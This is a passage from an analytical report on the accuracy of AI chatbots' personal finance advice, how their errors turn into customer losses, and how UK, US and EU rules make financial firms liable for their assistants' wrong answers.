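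All seven tools recommended withdrawing 4% for every version of the retired person, in line with traditional planning advice. For emergency savings, Claude recommended $37,500 regardless of race or gender, about $10,000 more than the average of the others, while ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger reserves for women and African Americans than for men and white people. For the investment, Meta AI suggested safer portfolios with fewer shares to women, and Gemini recommended seeing a professional instead of giving amounts.

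These results don't provide an error rate, because two different emergency funds can both be reasonable, and seven tools can agree on a wrong answer if they learned it from the same sources. The researchers judged the advice sound overall. The study can show unequal treatment, since race alone is a poor reason to change someone's savings target. But Peat's account doesn't mention repeated runs, which are needed to establish even this because a model may give different amounts when asked exactly the same question twice.

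*AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Vereckey, describes research in which AI advice encouraged people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they aged. But the advice often failed to adjust properly when someone lost a job. It also varied with how people wrote their prompts, which differed by gender, financial literacy and experience with language models. Most tests use clear questions written by experts, so they may overstate how well chatbots serve people who don't know which details matter.

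### Comparing the methods

The tests that scored answers differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

| Test | Who judged the answers | Treatment of an incomplete answer | Product tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Assessors and financial experts | Not a hallucination in itself | One firm's RAG service | 21.9% hallucinations (estimate) |
| Which?, 2025 | Its own experts | Loses some marks | Six public tools | Scores of 55–71% |
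| Which?, 2026 | Its own researchers | Loses some marks | Free versions of five tools | Scores of 60–68% |
| Saturn | Saturn, by its own criteria | Fails | Free and paid models | 57% failed |

The mortgage customer's question shows how much a result can depend on the marking scheme. Suppose an assistant correctly tells her in December 2026 that leaving her deal now would cost £5,400, but doesn't mention that the charge falls to 2% in March 2027. If her balance stays the same, waiting three months would save her £1,800. Under Cho and colleagues' scheme, the answer would count as correct because the tariff supports everything in it. Which? might deduct a few points for usefulness. Saturn would fail it if the date was on its list of required points.

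**Search settings** may also have affected the scores, though nobody has published a figure for how much. OpenAI told Which? in 2026 that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with search switched on, but the statement included no scores. Which? had warned in 2025 that web search is often off by default, so a test with default settings may be closer to what most people experience. Answers based on search can also be out of date. Google's Overviews, which summarise search results, still quoted the old capital gains tax rates.

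Searches can also turn up weak sources. Google's Overviews answered one question about ISAs with a link to an Instagram video, and ChatGPT cited a Reddit discussion on council tax. In the 2025 test, Copilot cited Which? itself on a travel question, but its answer did not follow the Which? advice.

**The age of the models** makes older results hard to use. *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice* (Al-Sibai) describes a test of 12 finance questions on models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3 Beta. Five staff members at Money graded the answers that OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 25 questions. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Shibli (2026) reported in the newspaper Al Bayan that newer models did better than earlier versions in Saturn's test.

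Even Saturn's test, the most recent, predates the models at the top of Vals AI's November leaderboard, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Those models would probably fail fewer of its questions, but it is hard to guess how many fewer. The leaderboard measures how well models do analysts' work on company filings, whereas many of the failures in Saturn's test came from leaving out a warning or a deadline. Many people also use free versions, which can be weaker than the top-ranked models.

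A bank also cannot assume that its own assistant would have the same error rate as those in these tests. Its assistant answers a narrower range of questions and has access to the bank's documents, which should prevent some errors, such as giving American answers to British questions. But it may run on a smaller model, and its search can return an outdated tariff.

### The missing human comparison

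The chatbot tests don't show how often people get the same questions wrong, which a customer choosing between a chatbot and a phone call needs to know. Which? presented its 2026 investigation as a contest between the tools and its journalists, but it published scores only for the tools. Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* compared chatbots' advice with guidance from human planners. That comparison treats the planners' guidance as the standard, so it can't show how often planners are wrong.

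Human advisers would also fail some of Saturn's questions, because an all-or-nothing standard is hard for anyone to meet. They might do better in a meeting than on a written test, since they can ask about a client's circumstances before answering. Call-centre staff, who often work from a script and under time pressure, might do worse. These studies give no basis for ranking any of them against a chatbot.

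The comparison is also becoming harder to make because staff use AI themselves. Randall mentions a warning from Macabacus, which makes software for finance teams, that most finance firms have sent clients an error generated by AI. The share of firms affected can be high even when few answers contain errors. For example, if each document had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such an error, a firm that sent 1,000 documents would have a 63% chance of sending at least one.

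A bank could make the comparison itself by putting a random sample of real questions to both its assistant and its call-centre staff, who would use their normal reference materials. Experts would then mark the answers without knowing which came from whom, recording false statements, omissions and needless refusals separately. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the bank would need roughly 450 answers from each group.

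## How a wrong answer costs a customer money

A customer loses money when she believes a chatbot's wrong answer, acts on it, doesn't notice the mistake in time to correct it, and nobody compensates her. Many people won't believe the answer, others won't act on it, and some will catch the mistake in time, so a chatbot can be wrong often and still cost its users very little.

### From the answer to the loss

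A mistake about tax on rental income can go unnoticed for a long time. The consumer group Which? asked the chatbot on GOV.UK, the British government's website, about tax on rent. The chatbot explained the basics, including the tax-free first £1,000 and the deadline for registering, but left out that landlords can't simply deduct mortgage interest as an expense.

Suppose a woman who pays income tax at 40% relies on such an answer and starts letting a flat in May 2026. Over the tax year she receives £12,000 in rent and pays £6,000 in mortgage interest. She expects to pay 40% of the £6,000 difference, or £2,400. She actually owes 40% of all the rent, less a credit worth 20% of the interest:

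$$0.4\times 12{,}000-0.2\times 6{,}000=3{,}600$$

She may not find out until she fills in her tax return, which is due by 31 January 2028. By then she will have signed a tenancy agreement and probably spent the money. Her loss is whatever she would have gained by knowing earlier, for example by charging more rent or not letting the flat at all. The extra £1,200 isn't exactly a loss, because she owed that tax regardless of the chatbot's answer.

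People are fairly wary of what chatbots tell them. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK adults, carried out for the Mills Review. Among respondents who had used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information.

Customers can miss an error in a clear explanation. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the GOV.UK chatbot on the rule that makes pensioners with incomes over £35,000 repay their winter fuel payment. The first line of the answer was correct only if the pension was the person's sole income. The chatbot then suggested checking total income, but LITRG points out that some users will stop reading after the first line. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen found that most language models give investment advice in confident, friendly language and add a standard warning to do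 your own research. That warning does little for customers who lack the time or skill to follow it.

In the FCA survey, people who had used AI to choose a financial product also reported what they did next. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the answer with other information, 13% to 21% spoke to someone at a financial firm or similar organisation, and 14% to 25% followed the AI's suggestion. People could choose several replies, so some of those who followed the suggestion had probably checked it first. The replies were self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they check. Even a careful check is better at catching a wrong figure than an omission. The landlord could look up the £1,000 allowance, find that it was correct and trust the rest of the answer.

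A simple formula puts these steps together:

$$\text{total loss}=N\times w\times a\times u\times L$$

Customers' total loss is $NwauL$, where $N$ is the number of answers, $w$ the share that are wrong, $a$ the share of wrong answers that customers act on, $u$ the share of those actions that they can't undo in time, and $L$ the average unreimbursed loss from each action they can't undo. If an assistant gives 100,000 answers, 5% are wrong, customers act on a fifth of the wrong ones and can't undo half of those actions in time, and the average loss is £300, customers lose £150,000 in total.

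A firm can reduce this total without improving the model. If the bank in the mortgage example always shows borrowers the exact early repayment charge before they commit, $u$ falls to almost zero for that question. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has no such control over what users do next.

### What makes an error expensive

Someone who cashes in a whole pension on a chatbot's advice usually can't put the money back on the same terms. Other mistakes are easy to reverse. HMRC, the UK tax authority, often takes too much tax from a first pension withdrawal because it applies a temporary tax code, but it has a process for refunding the excess. Grice (2026) reports in *'Absurd': Pension savers refunded £188m after HMRC overtaxes withdrawals* that tens of thousands of people got money back last year, though they had to wait for it.

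Delay makes an error more expensive because the options for correcting it expire. A saver who has misunderstood an allowance can still change her plans if she finds out in March, but not in May, because the tax year ends on 5 April. Fixing a mortgage rate and making an insurance claim also have deadlines, and a customer who trusts the assistant has no reason to check the rules again before the deadline passes.

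The same wrong answer can also reach many people. An adviser who misremembers a rule misleads their own clients, but an old tariff in a bank's document store can mislead every borrower who asks about it. If 2,000 borrowers ask before the bank replaces the tariff, all of them may hear that leaving costs £5,400 when it costs £3,600. The bank has a record of who asked, so it can contact them, but users of a public chatbot who got the same wrong answer are unlikely to learn of the mistake.

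A customer who checks an answer with a second chatbot may not catch the error, because different tools can make the same mistake. ChatGPT and Copilot both accepted the false £25,000 ISA allowance in the Which? test, and Microsoft has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models.

### The £17,500 pension charge

Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, describes two potentially expensive errors from Saturn's test. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC. Chen writes that the model nearly cost a pension holder this sum, but the model was answering a test question, so the error isn't evidence that a real saver came close to paying it.

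Chen doesn't give the question or explain where the £17,500 comes from, and more than one tax rule could produce it. One is the annual allowance, the amount people can pay into pensions each year with tax relief. It is normally £60,000, but it falls to £10,000 for contributions to most personal and workplace pots once someone starts taking flexible taxable income from a pension.

Suppose a 57-year-old has done this and asks how much she can still pay in. The chatbot gives the standard £60,000, and in May 2026 she contributes £53,750. She is £43,750 over her real limit. If HMRC taxes all of the excess at 40%, the charge is

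$$0.4\times(53{,}750-10{,}000)=17{,}500$$

An early withdrawal could lead to the same £17,500 bill. A person who takes £43,750 from a pension before the minimum age (55 for most people until April 2028) normally faces a 40% charge, and sometimes a surcharge as well.

The saver has to pay a £17,500 charge on her excess contributions, but she loses less than that because the charge mainly takes back the tax relief she received on the same £43,750. Had she known the limit, she would have paid 40% income tax on that money and kept £26,250. After the charge she is in the same position, except that the money is in a pension and she will pay tax on it again when she takes it out. If a quarter is tax-free and she pays 20% on the rest, this second tax costs her about £6,560. She also has to find the £17,500 in cash while her contribution stays in the pension, and she can't usually get an excess contribution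 back.

She may also find out late, because her pension provider has until October 2027 to send a statement showing that she went over the limit. The provider should have sent her a letter about the lower limit when she first took the income, so she could catch the mistake if she remembers that letter.

People already exceed their pension limits without using AI. International Adviser's *Pensions annual allowance breaches jump 22%* reports that 30,440 people declared excess contributions in their tax returns for 2024/25, worth £672 million in total. The average excess was about £22,000, which would mean a charge of roughly £8,800 at 40%, so a bill of £17,500 would be large but believable. A wealth manager quoted in the article suspects that many high earners were caught out by a separate rule that reduces the allowance as income rises. Chatbots can repeat the familiar £60,000 limit to people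 in either situation, because the right limit depends on facts that the person may not think to mention.

### The payment holiday

In the other error, a Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday, or deferral, would not affect her credit score.

This answer was once close to correct. Early in the pandemic, the FCA told lenders not to record agreed payment deferrals as missed payments, but that rule ended in 2021. Under the Mortgage Charter, which most large lenders joined in 2023, borrowers who are up to date can pay only the interest for six months without harming their credit score. A model may have learned either rule and applied it to all payment holidays.

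Chen's correction that a payment holiday is not neutral for credit is a little too broad, because the effect depends on the lender and the contract. Some mortgages allow borrowers who have overpaid to take a break, and the lender may continue to report the account as up to date. In other cases the lender records an arrangement or a shortfall, which other lenders can see for six years. It is more useful to tell the customer that a payment holiday may affect her credit file and that she should ask how her lender will record it before she agrees.

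The customer would probably discover the mistake when she applied for her next mortgage. If the entry on her credit file raised her rate by half a percentage point on a £180,000 loan, she would pay about £900 more a year, or £1,800 over a two-year deal. She could add an explanation to the file, but she couldn't have an accurate entry removed.

The wrong answer caused this loss only if the borrower had a better alternative. If she had enough savings to cover three payments, she might have used that money had she known about the risk. If she had no savings, the payment holiday was still her better choice, because missing the payments would have damaged her credit file more.

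### How many people rely on chatbots

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary widely. In the FCA's April survey, about 18% of adults had used AI for personal finance or to choose a financial product, which would be roughly 10 million people. Raconteur cites a Lloyds Bank estimate that more than 28 million adults used AI tools for financial guidance in a year. In *AI investment advice*, Powell cites a survey of 1,000 UK adults by the research company STRAT7, in which 55% did so at least sometimes. The estimates may differ partly because someone who once asked ChatGPT what an ISA is might count as a user in one survey but not in another.

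People seem to use AI most where mistakes can be costly. About a third of people who had dealt with pensions or investments in the previous year used AI, as did nearly half of the small group looking for debt advice. Of people who used AI for personal finance tasks, 61% asked it what they should do.

The survey also asked what people could do if something went wrong after they used a tool such as ChatGPT for advice on investments. The right answer was that they had no formal route to complain or get redress.

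| | All adults | Have used AI | Use AI for finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew there was no formal route | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Chose at least one route that doesn't apply | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Didn't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

The people most exposed to a loss were twice as likely as the average adult to expect protection they don't have. It isn't clear from the survey whether using the tools gives people false confidence or whether people who already feel protected are readier to use them. Among regular users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, 39% thought they could complain, compared with 18% of more sceptical users.

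In July 2026 the FCA ran a smaller survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the official schemes if the advice went wrong. Some of the 44% may have had a specialist advice tool in mind, which probably would fall under the FCA's rules.

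Most of those investors knew that AI can be wrong (73%) and that they should check its sources (86%). Yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone, so some must have believed this while knowing they should check the sources. Telling people plainly that they will bear the loss may therefore do more good than warning them that chatbots make mistakes.

Older people are more cautious about the largest financial decisions. Actuarial Post's *Expert backed AI earns pension savers trust* reports that only 5% of people aged 50 and over plan to rely on AI tools before taking money from a pension. For now, that limits how many people are at risk from errors like the £17,500 charge.

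### Recorded losses

In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026).

The Pearl.com survey relies on what people remember, and the company benefits if people prefer professionals to chatbots. Its sample of 2,000 is large enough, but nobody checked whether the losses happened or whether the advice caused them. A person whose shares fell after a chatbot recommended them may blame the chatbot even if the recommendation was reasonable. The survey's 19% figure is also slightly higher than the share of UK adults in the FCA survey who had used AI for finance at all, although Americans may use it more.

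In *The Cost of Bad Advice*, a survey by the credit card company Zable, 21% of UK credit card holders said bad advice about credit cards had cost them at least £100 in the past year, and 22% said the same of bad investing advice. The comparison with the Pearl.com figure is rough, because Zable asked about bad advice generally, in another country and over a set period. But the similar figures suggest that about a fifth of people will report such a loss whatever the source of the advice, so the Pearl.com figure can't show that chatbots are worse than friends, websites or salespeople.

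Powell describes a December 2025 survey of 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers by Dext, which sells bookkeeping software. Half said they knew of businesses that had lost money through AI-generated advice, for example by overpaying tax or incurring fines. Accountants are better placed than their clients to recognise a tax mistake, but the survey doesn't show how common these losses are. Several respondents may have had the same business in mind, and someone with hundreds of clients could have answered yes because of one.

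Few individual cases are well documented, and the best known involve AI used for legal help. Felicity Harber appealed to a tax tribunal against a £3,265 penalty and submitted nine case summaries that an AI had invented. She lost in 2023, but HMRC had imposed the penalty before AI was used. *The age of AI advisers?* (Bradley and Spurr, 2025) discusses a later tax case, *HMRC v Gunnarsson*, as another warning about using AI for legal advice. Neither case concerns a saver or borrower who followed a chatbot's financial advice and lost a known sum.

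The small number of cases is weak evidence that losses are rare. Someone who loses money through a general-purpose chatbot has no ombudsman to complain to, so the loss produces no published decision. A bank's customer can complain, but the complaint may be recorded as a dispute about a charge, with no mention of the assistant. Other people don't realize they have lost money. A borrower who stays in an expensive mortgage because an assistant overstated the exit charge may never learn that she could have left.

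### The comparison with no advice

A chatbot that is worse than a good adviser may still be better than the help most people get. Mills reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. Corporate Adviser (2026) reports that 25% of advisers are willing to take clients with less than £50,000 to invest, down from 52% six years earlier, and that people make over 70% of pension withdrawals without regulated advice. Cost is a large part of the problem. Saturn's new software is meant to make smaller clients worthwhile for advice firms, but Professional Adviser reports that its target is £800 for an advice process, which is 16% of a £5,000 savings pot.

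Even people who can afford a financial adviser often don't hire one. In *Why people like me can afford but don’t employ a financial advisor*, Tapper (2026) argues that an AI subscription costs so little that households barely notice it among their other subscriptions, and that people now compare human advisers with it.

Customers can also lose money by doing nothing. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If the owners could earn two percentage points more elsewhere, they are giving up £6 billion a year. A chatbot needs little knowledge of tax law to suggest comparing savings rates. In the 2026 Which? test, the tools did well on questions about how to pay off debt and how much the state pension is worth.

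Evidence that chatbots improve people's decisions is thin. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) lists wider access to advice and better decisions as possible, rather than measured, benefits. The research in the MIT Sloan article had mixed results. In the FCA survey, 46% of people who had used AI for finance mentioned convenience when describing their experience, and 9% mentioned learning or greater confidence. Only 19% of AI users expected it to help them make fewer mistakes.

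Some people do find chatbots useful for financial advice. In *Using AI for financial advice*, on a MoneySavingExpert forum, sassman describes how three chatbots produced a schedule of mortgage overpayments that the poster had not thought of. The poster tested the schedule before trusting it. That was wise because a plan that exceeded the lender's annual overpayment limit could have triggered an early repayment charge.

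Whether chatbots help customers on balance depends heavily on rare, large errors. Suppose 1,000 people with idle savings ask a chatbot what to do, and 900 of them move their money and earn £300 more in a year, a total gain of £270,000. Sixteen errors costing £17,500 each would wipe out that gain, even if the other 98% of the group lost nothing. A chatbot could therefore be well worth using for questions about savings rates but a bad choice for questions about pension contributions.

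In an interview with MIT CSAIL, the economist Andrew Lo similarly recommends using current models to frame questions, map out options and prepare for a conversation with a human adviser, rather than acting directly on their output. This is sensible, but it assumes that the customer has an adviser to talk to.

Financially vulnerable people have the most to gain from free help, but they may benefit less than others, and they have the least money to absorb a mistake. Saturn found that free models failed more often than paid ones, and Randall notes that people who can't afford an adviser are the most likely to rely on free tools. In the FCA survey, 46% of financially vulnerable people said they would use an AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations, compared with 36% of all adults.

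However, customers can sometimes get help without using a chatbot. Powell points out that the government-backed MoneyHelper service offers free guidance, and that people over 50 with the common type of pension pot can book a free Pension Wise appointment. These services don't recommend products, but they could have told the saver in the pension example about her £10,000 limit. Mills proposes adding an AI service run in the public interest, which could make that kind of help available at any hour. It would need testing against both a commercial chatbot and a MoneyHelper call, by comparing the decisions people make after using each.

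## What financial firms owe customers for their assistants' answers

A customer who loses money by relying on her bank's own assistant has rights that a ChatGPT user lacks. The bank is responsible for what its assistant tells her, much as it is for what its call-centre staff tell her. In the UK, the US and the EU, this responsibility comes mainly from general rules that don't mention language models. They make it fairly clear who is responsible for a wrong answer, but not how often an assistant is allowed to be wrong.

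### One misstated fee

Suppose the assistant tells the mortgage customer that leaving her fixed-rate deal will cost £3,600, when the charge under her contract is £5,400. A cheaper mortgage elsewhere would save her £4,500 over the rest of the fixed period, after the other costs of switching, so she switches. She doesn't notice the correct figure in the closing papers until after she has paid.

| | Saving from the new mortgage | Exit charge | Result |
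|---|---|---|---|
| What she expected | £4,500 | £3,600 | £900 gain |
| What happened | £4,500 | £5,400 | £900 loss |
| If she had stayed | £0 | £0 | £0 |

UK rules require a lender's communications to be clear, fair and not misleading, whether a person or a model wrote them. The £3,600 figure was plainly misleading. But some of the bank's duties depend on whether it took reasonable care, so the figure alone doesn't put it in breach of all of them. A bank would have a much better defence if it had tested its assistant on exit charges and removed old tariffs.

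The figure alone is information, not advice. If the assistant had also recommended a particular new mortgage from the same bank, that would have been regulated advice, and a recommendation based on the wrong exit charge would be hard to defend. A language model can easily go from giving information to giving advice, for example by following "switching would save you £900" with "so the two-year deal is your best option".

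When the customer finds out, she may type in the chat, "You told me it was £3,600, and I've just paid £5,400." Under the FCA's rules this is probably a complaint, because she is expressing dissatisfaction and alleging a financial loss. She doesn't need to use the word "complaint" or fill in a form, so an assistant that only apologises and explains the tariff has failed her again. The bank normally has eight weeks to send a final response, after which she can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. If she accepts the ombudsman's decision, the bank has to comply.

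The ombudsman usually tries to put customers who were given wrong information where they would have been with the right information. She would have stayed in her old deal, so her loss is £900, though she may expect the full £1,800 difference between the two charges. The ombudsman may also add something for distress. If the new mortgage had saved her £7,000, she would have switched anyway, and the wrong answer would have caused her an unpleasant surprise but no financial loss.

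The bank and the customer will both need a record of the conversation. The bank should keep the text, the retrieved passages and the model version, or it won't be able to tell whether an error came from an old tariff or a misread row. Under its complaint rules, the FCA expects firms to look for recurring problems, such as an old tariff, and to consider affected customers who haven't complained.

The bank can't send her to the company that built the model. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI*, a summary by an accountancy firm, lists the outsourcing and complaint-handling rules among those that apply to AI. Under the outsourcing rules, a firm that pays somebody else to do its work keeps its regulatory responsibilities. The bank may be able to recover the £900 from the supplier, depending on their contract, but this doesn't affect her claim.

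### The Consumer Duty and senior managers

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. It must also support them after a sale and give them information they can understand. PwC's *Scaling customer facing AI unlocking better outcomes and Consumer Duty compliance* describes the Duty as one of the main standards the FCA will use to assess AI that deals with customers.

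For the misstated fee, much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. A bank can easily foresee that an old tariff will produce wrong answers and that borrowers will act on them, though it can't foresee every odd sentence a model might write. The Duty doesn't require a bank to prevent all harm, but a bank that knows its assistant sometimes invents charges would struggle to argue that further invented charges were unforeseeable.

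The Duty also expects firms to test important communications with customers where appropriate. A bank can show a letter to a sample of customers before posting it to everyone. An assistant writes each answer only when somebody asks, so the bank can test the system beforehand but not the answer itself. If the assistant uses fixed wording for charges, the bank can test that part of the answer in advance, as it would a letter.

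Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, although they can sue over breaches of many other FCA rules. In practice, the FCA enforces the Duty, and individual customers rely on the ombudsman, who takes the FCA's rules into account.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The FCA defines no senior role specifically for AI. A bank therefore has to decide whether the head of mortgages, the head of operations or the chief risk officer is responsible for the assistant, and it could find that none of the three is responsible for an error in the tariff index.

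A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that both regimes will stay as they are after the Mills Review, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to AI that acts autonomously.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples to help firms apply these rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on supervision, discussions with industry and two testing schemes: AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI in real markets with the regulator's support, and the Supercharged Sandbox, which supports experiments at an earlier stage. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three subjects the examples cover: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

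Some of the poor practice concerns tools that firms should have tested better or never built. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports a speech given the same day by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer. Rusu criticised firms for developing tools that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or had overstated capabilities. A bank would be overstating its assistant's capabilities if it advertised the assistant as able to explain any charge when it had access only to the current tariff. Firms have also used AI to decide when a complaint is serious enough to pass to a person, which would help the customer who typed her complaint into the chat.

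O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA warned of a risk that firms would rely too heavily on suppliers. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that, in discussions with about 140 firms during 2025, the FCA found that checking suppliers' use of AI against a firm's own risk framework was a challenge. A supplier's general benchmark scores don't measure how well its model reads a particular bank's tariff. They also go out of date when the supplier updates the model, so a bank needs its own test questions and should rerun them after every change.

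After launching an assistant, firms also need to monitor what happens to customers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) covers a separate FCA review, published in July, of how firms do this under the Consumer Duty. The FCA accepts that a small firm can follow a short list of indicators if it can show how it finds and deals with harm. The number of conversations or the average satisfaction score would be a poor indicator for an assistant, because the mortgage customer was presumably satisfied with the answer until she received the bill. The bank would learn more by comparing the charges its assistant quoted with those customers later paid.

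Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to examine firms' use of AI more closely and recommends that firms compare each use with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone took a similar view in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* and called for different controls for different uses of AI. But the examples explain existing rules without adding new ones. A bank whose assistant gets 3% of charges wrong can't find out from the rules whether that is acceptable.

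### Agents that act on a wrong figure

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. Its main concern is with AI agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. A firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an agent whether the firm built it or bought it. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

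An agent makes the misstated fee more dangerous because it can act before the customer has a chance to notice the mistake. If the mortgage customer tells the bank's agent to close her loan "if it costs less than £4,000", an agent that wrongly puts the charge at £3,600 will go ahead. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits. A sensible limit would be to prevent the agent from closing a mortgage until ordinary software has calculated the charge and the customer has confirmed it.

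Customers will also send their own agents to deal with banks. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms also have to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all. If a customer's agent acts on a fee that the bank's assistant misstated, the error still came from the bank, but the bank may argue that a competent agent would have checked the contract. There is no settled rule for dividing the loss in such a case.

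### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers to serious harm. It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to guard against harm from it.

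The regulators accepted that firms needed more clarity, but not that they needed new rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators agree that existing frameworks already cover AI, and the FCA promised examples instead of rules. In June, the FCA's Alex Smith said the examples had to reflect the latest cases from industry, the trade publication FOW (2026) reported. In October, three days after the examples appeared, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out lobbying for a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

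The FCA met the committee's deadline and covered both of its subjects, but it is doubtful whether the examples amount to comprehensive guidance. A senior manager can learn from them that overreliance on a supplier is poor practice, but still has to judge how much testing is enough.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer concerns an airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that Air Canada didn't give the reduction after travel.

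Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

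Air Canada made two arguments that a bank might also try. The tribunal understood the first to be that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The second was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. By the same reasoning, the mortgage customer could rely on the assistant's figure of £3,600 without looking up the tariff.

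The ruling has limited legal weight. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and its small-claims limit is 5,000 Canadian dollars. Air Canada submitted little evidence, so a better-prepared company might do better. The tribunal also didn't have to decide whether a prominent warning that the chatbot could be wrong would have made it unreasonable to rely on the answer. The conversation took place the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot probably wasn't built on a modern language model.

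Still, the reasoning would be familiar to an English judge, because the law of negligent misstatement in both countries goes back to the same 1963 House of Lords decision, *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. English courts could easily reach the same result for a bank. The closing papers would weaken the mortgage customer's claim, since they gave her the exact charge before she paid, whereas the airline's correct rule was on a page that Moffatt had no particular reason to open.

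### United States

FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, regulates American brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the generative AI section of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, such as a misread rule or wrong client or market data. It suggests that firms test for accuracy and reliability before launch, then monitor and log prompts and answers, record which version of the model was in use and have people review the output.

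These are suggestions, and FINRA stresses that the report creates no new obligations. Existing rules still bind firms, and FINRA has told them that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool produces them. If a broker's assistant told a customer that moving her account to a competitor was free when it cost $75, the rule against false or misleading communications would apply. The firm would also have to show that it supervised the assistant properly.

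In July 2023 the SEC proposed special rules requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use to deal with investors. Critics objected that the proposal was broad enough to cover a simple spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. It targeted software that steers customers towards whatever profits the firm, so it would have done little about accidental errors. Investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which includes a duty of care, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, with no exception in either case for advice written by a machine.

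*Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), is the most detailed American document for banks, but it is now mostly of historical interest. It estimated that 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave inaccurate information or failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction. Some customers also got stuck in loops of useless replies without reaching a person. Most of the chatbots it described followed scripts or fixed rules, so hallucination was a smaller part of the problem than it is now.

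The report was research and created no duties. In August 2024 the CFPB planned rules or guidance on chatbots that waste customers' time, but it hadn't finished any rule when the administration changed in January 2025. Its new leaders told staff to halve the number of examinations, and in May they withdrew 67 guidance documents. The federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices remains, so a bank that misstates a fee can still break the law, but customers have less reason to expect the CFPB to notice.

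### European Union

The EU's AI Act requires little of an assistant that only answers questions. Companies have to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A bank that clearly labels its assistant meets this duty even if the assistant misstates fees. The duty has applied since August 2026, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

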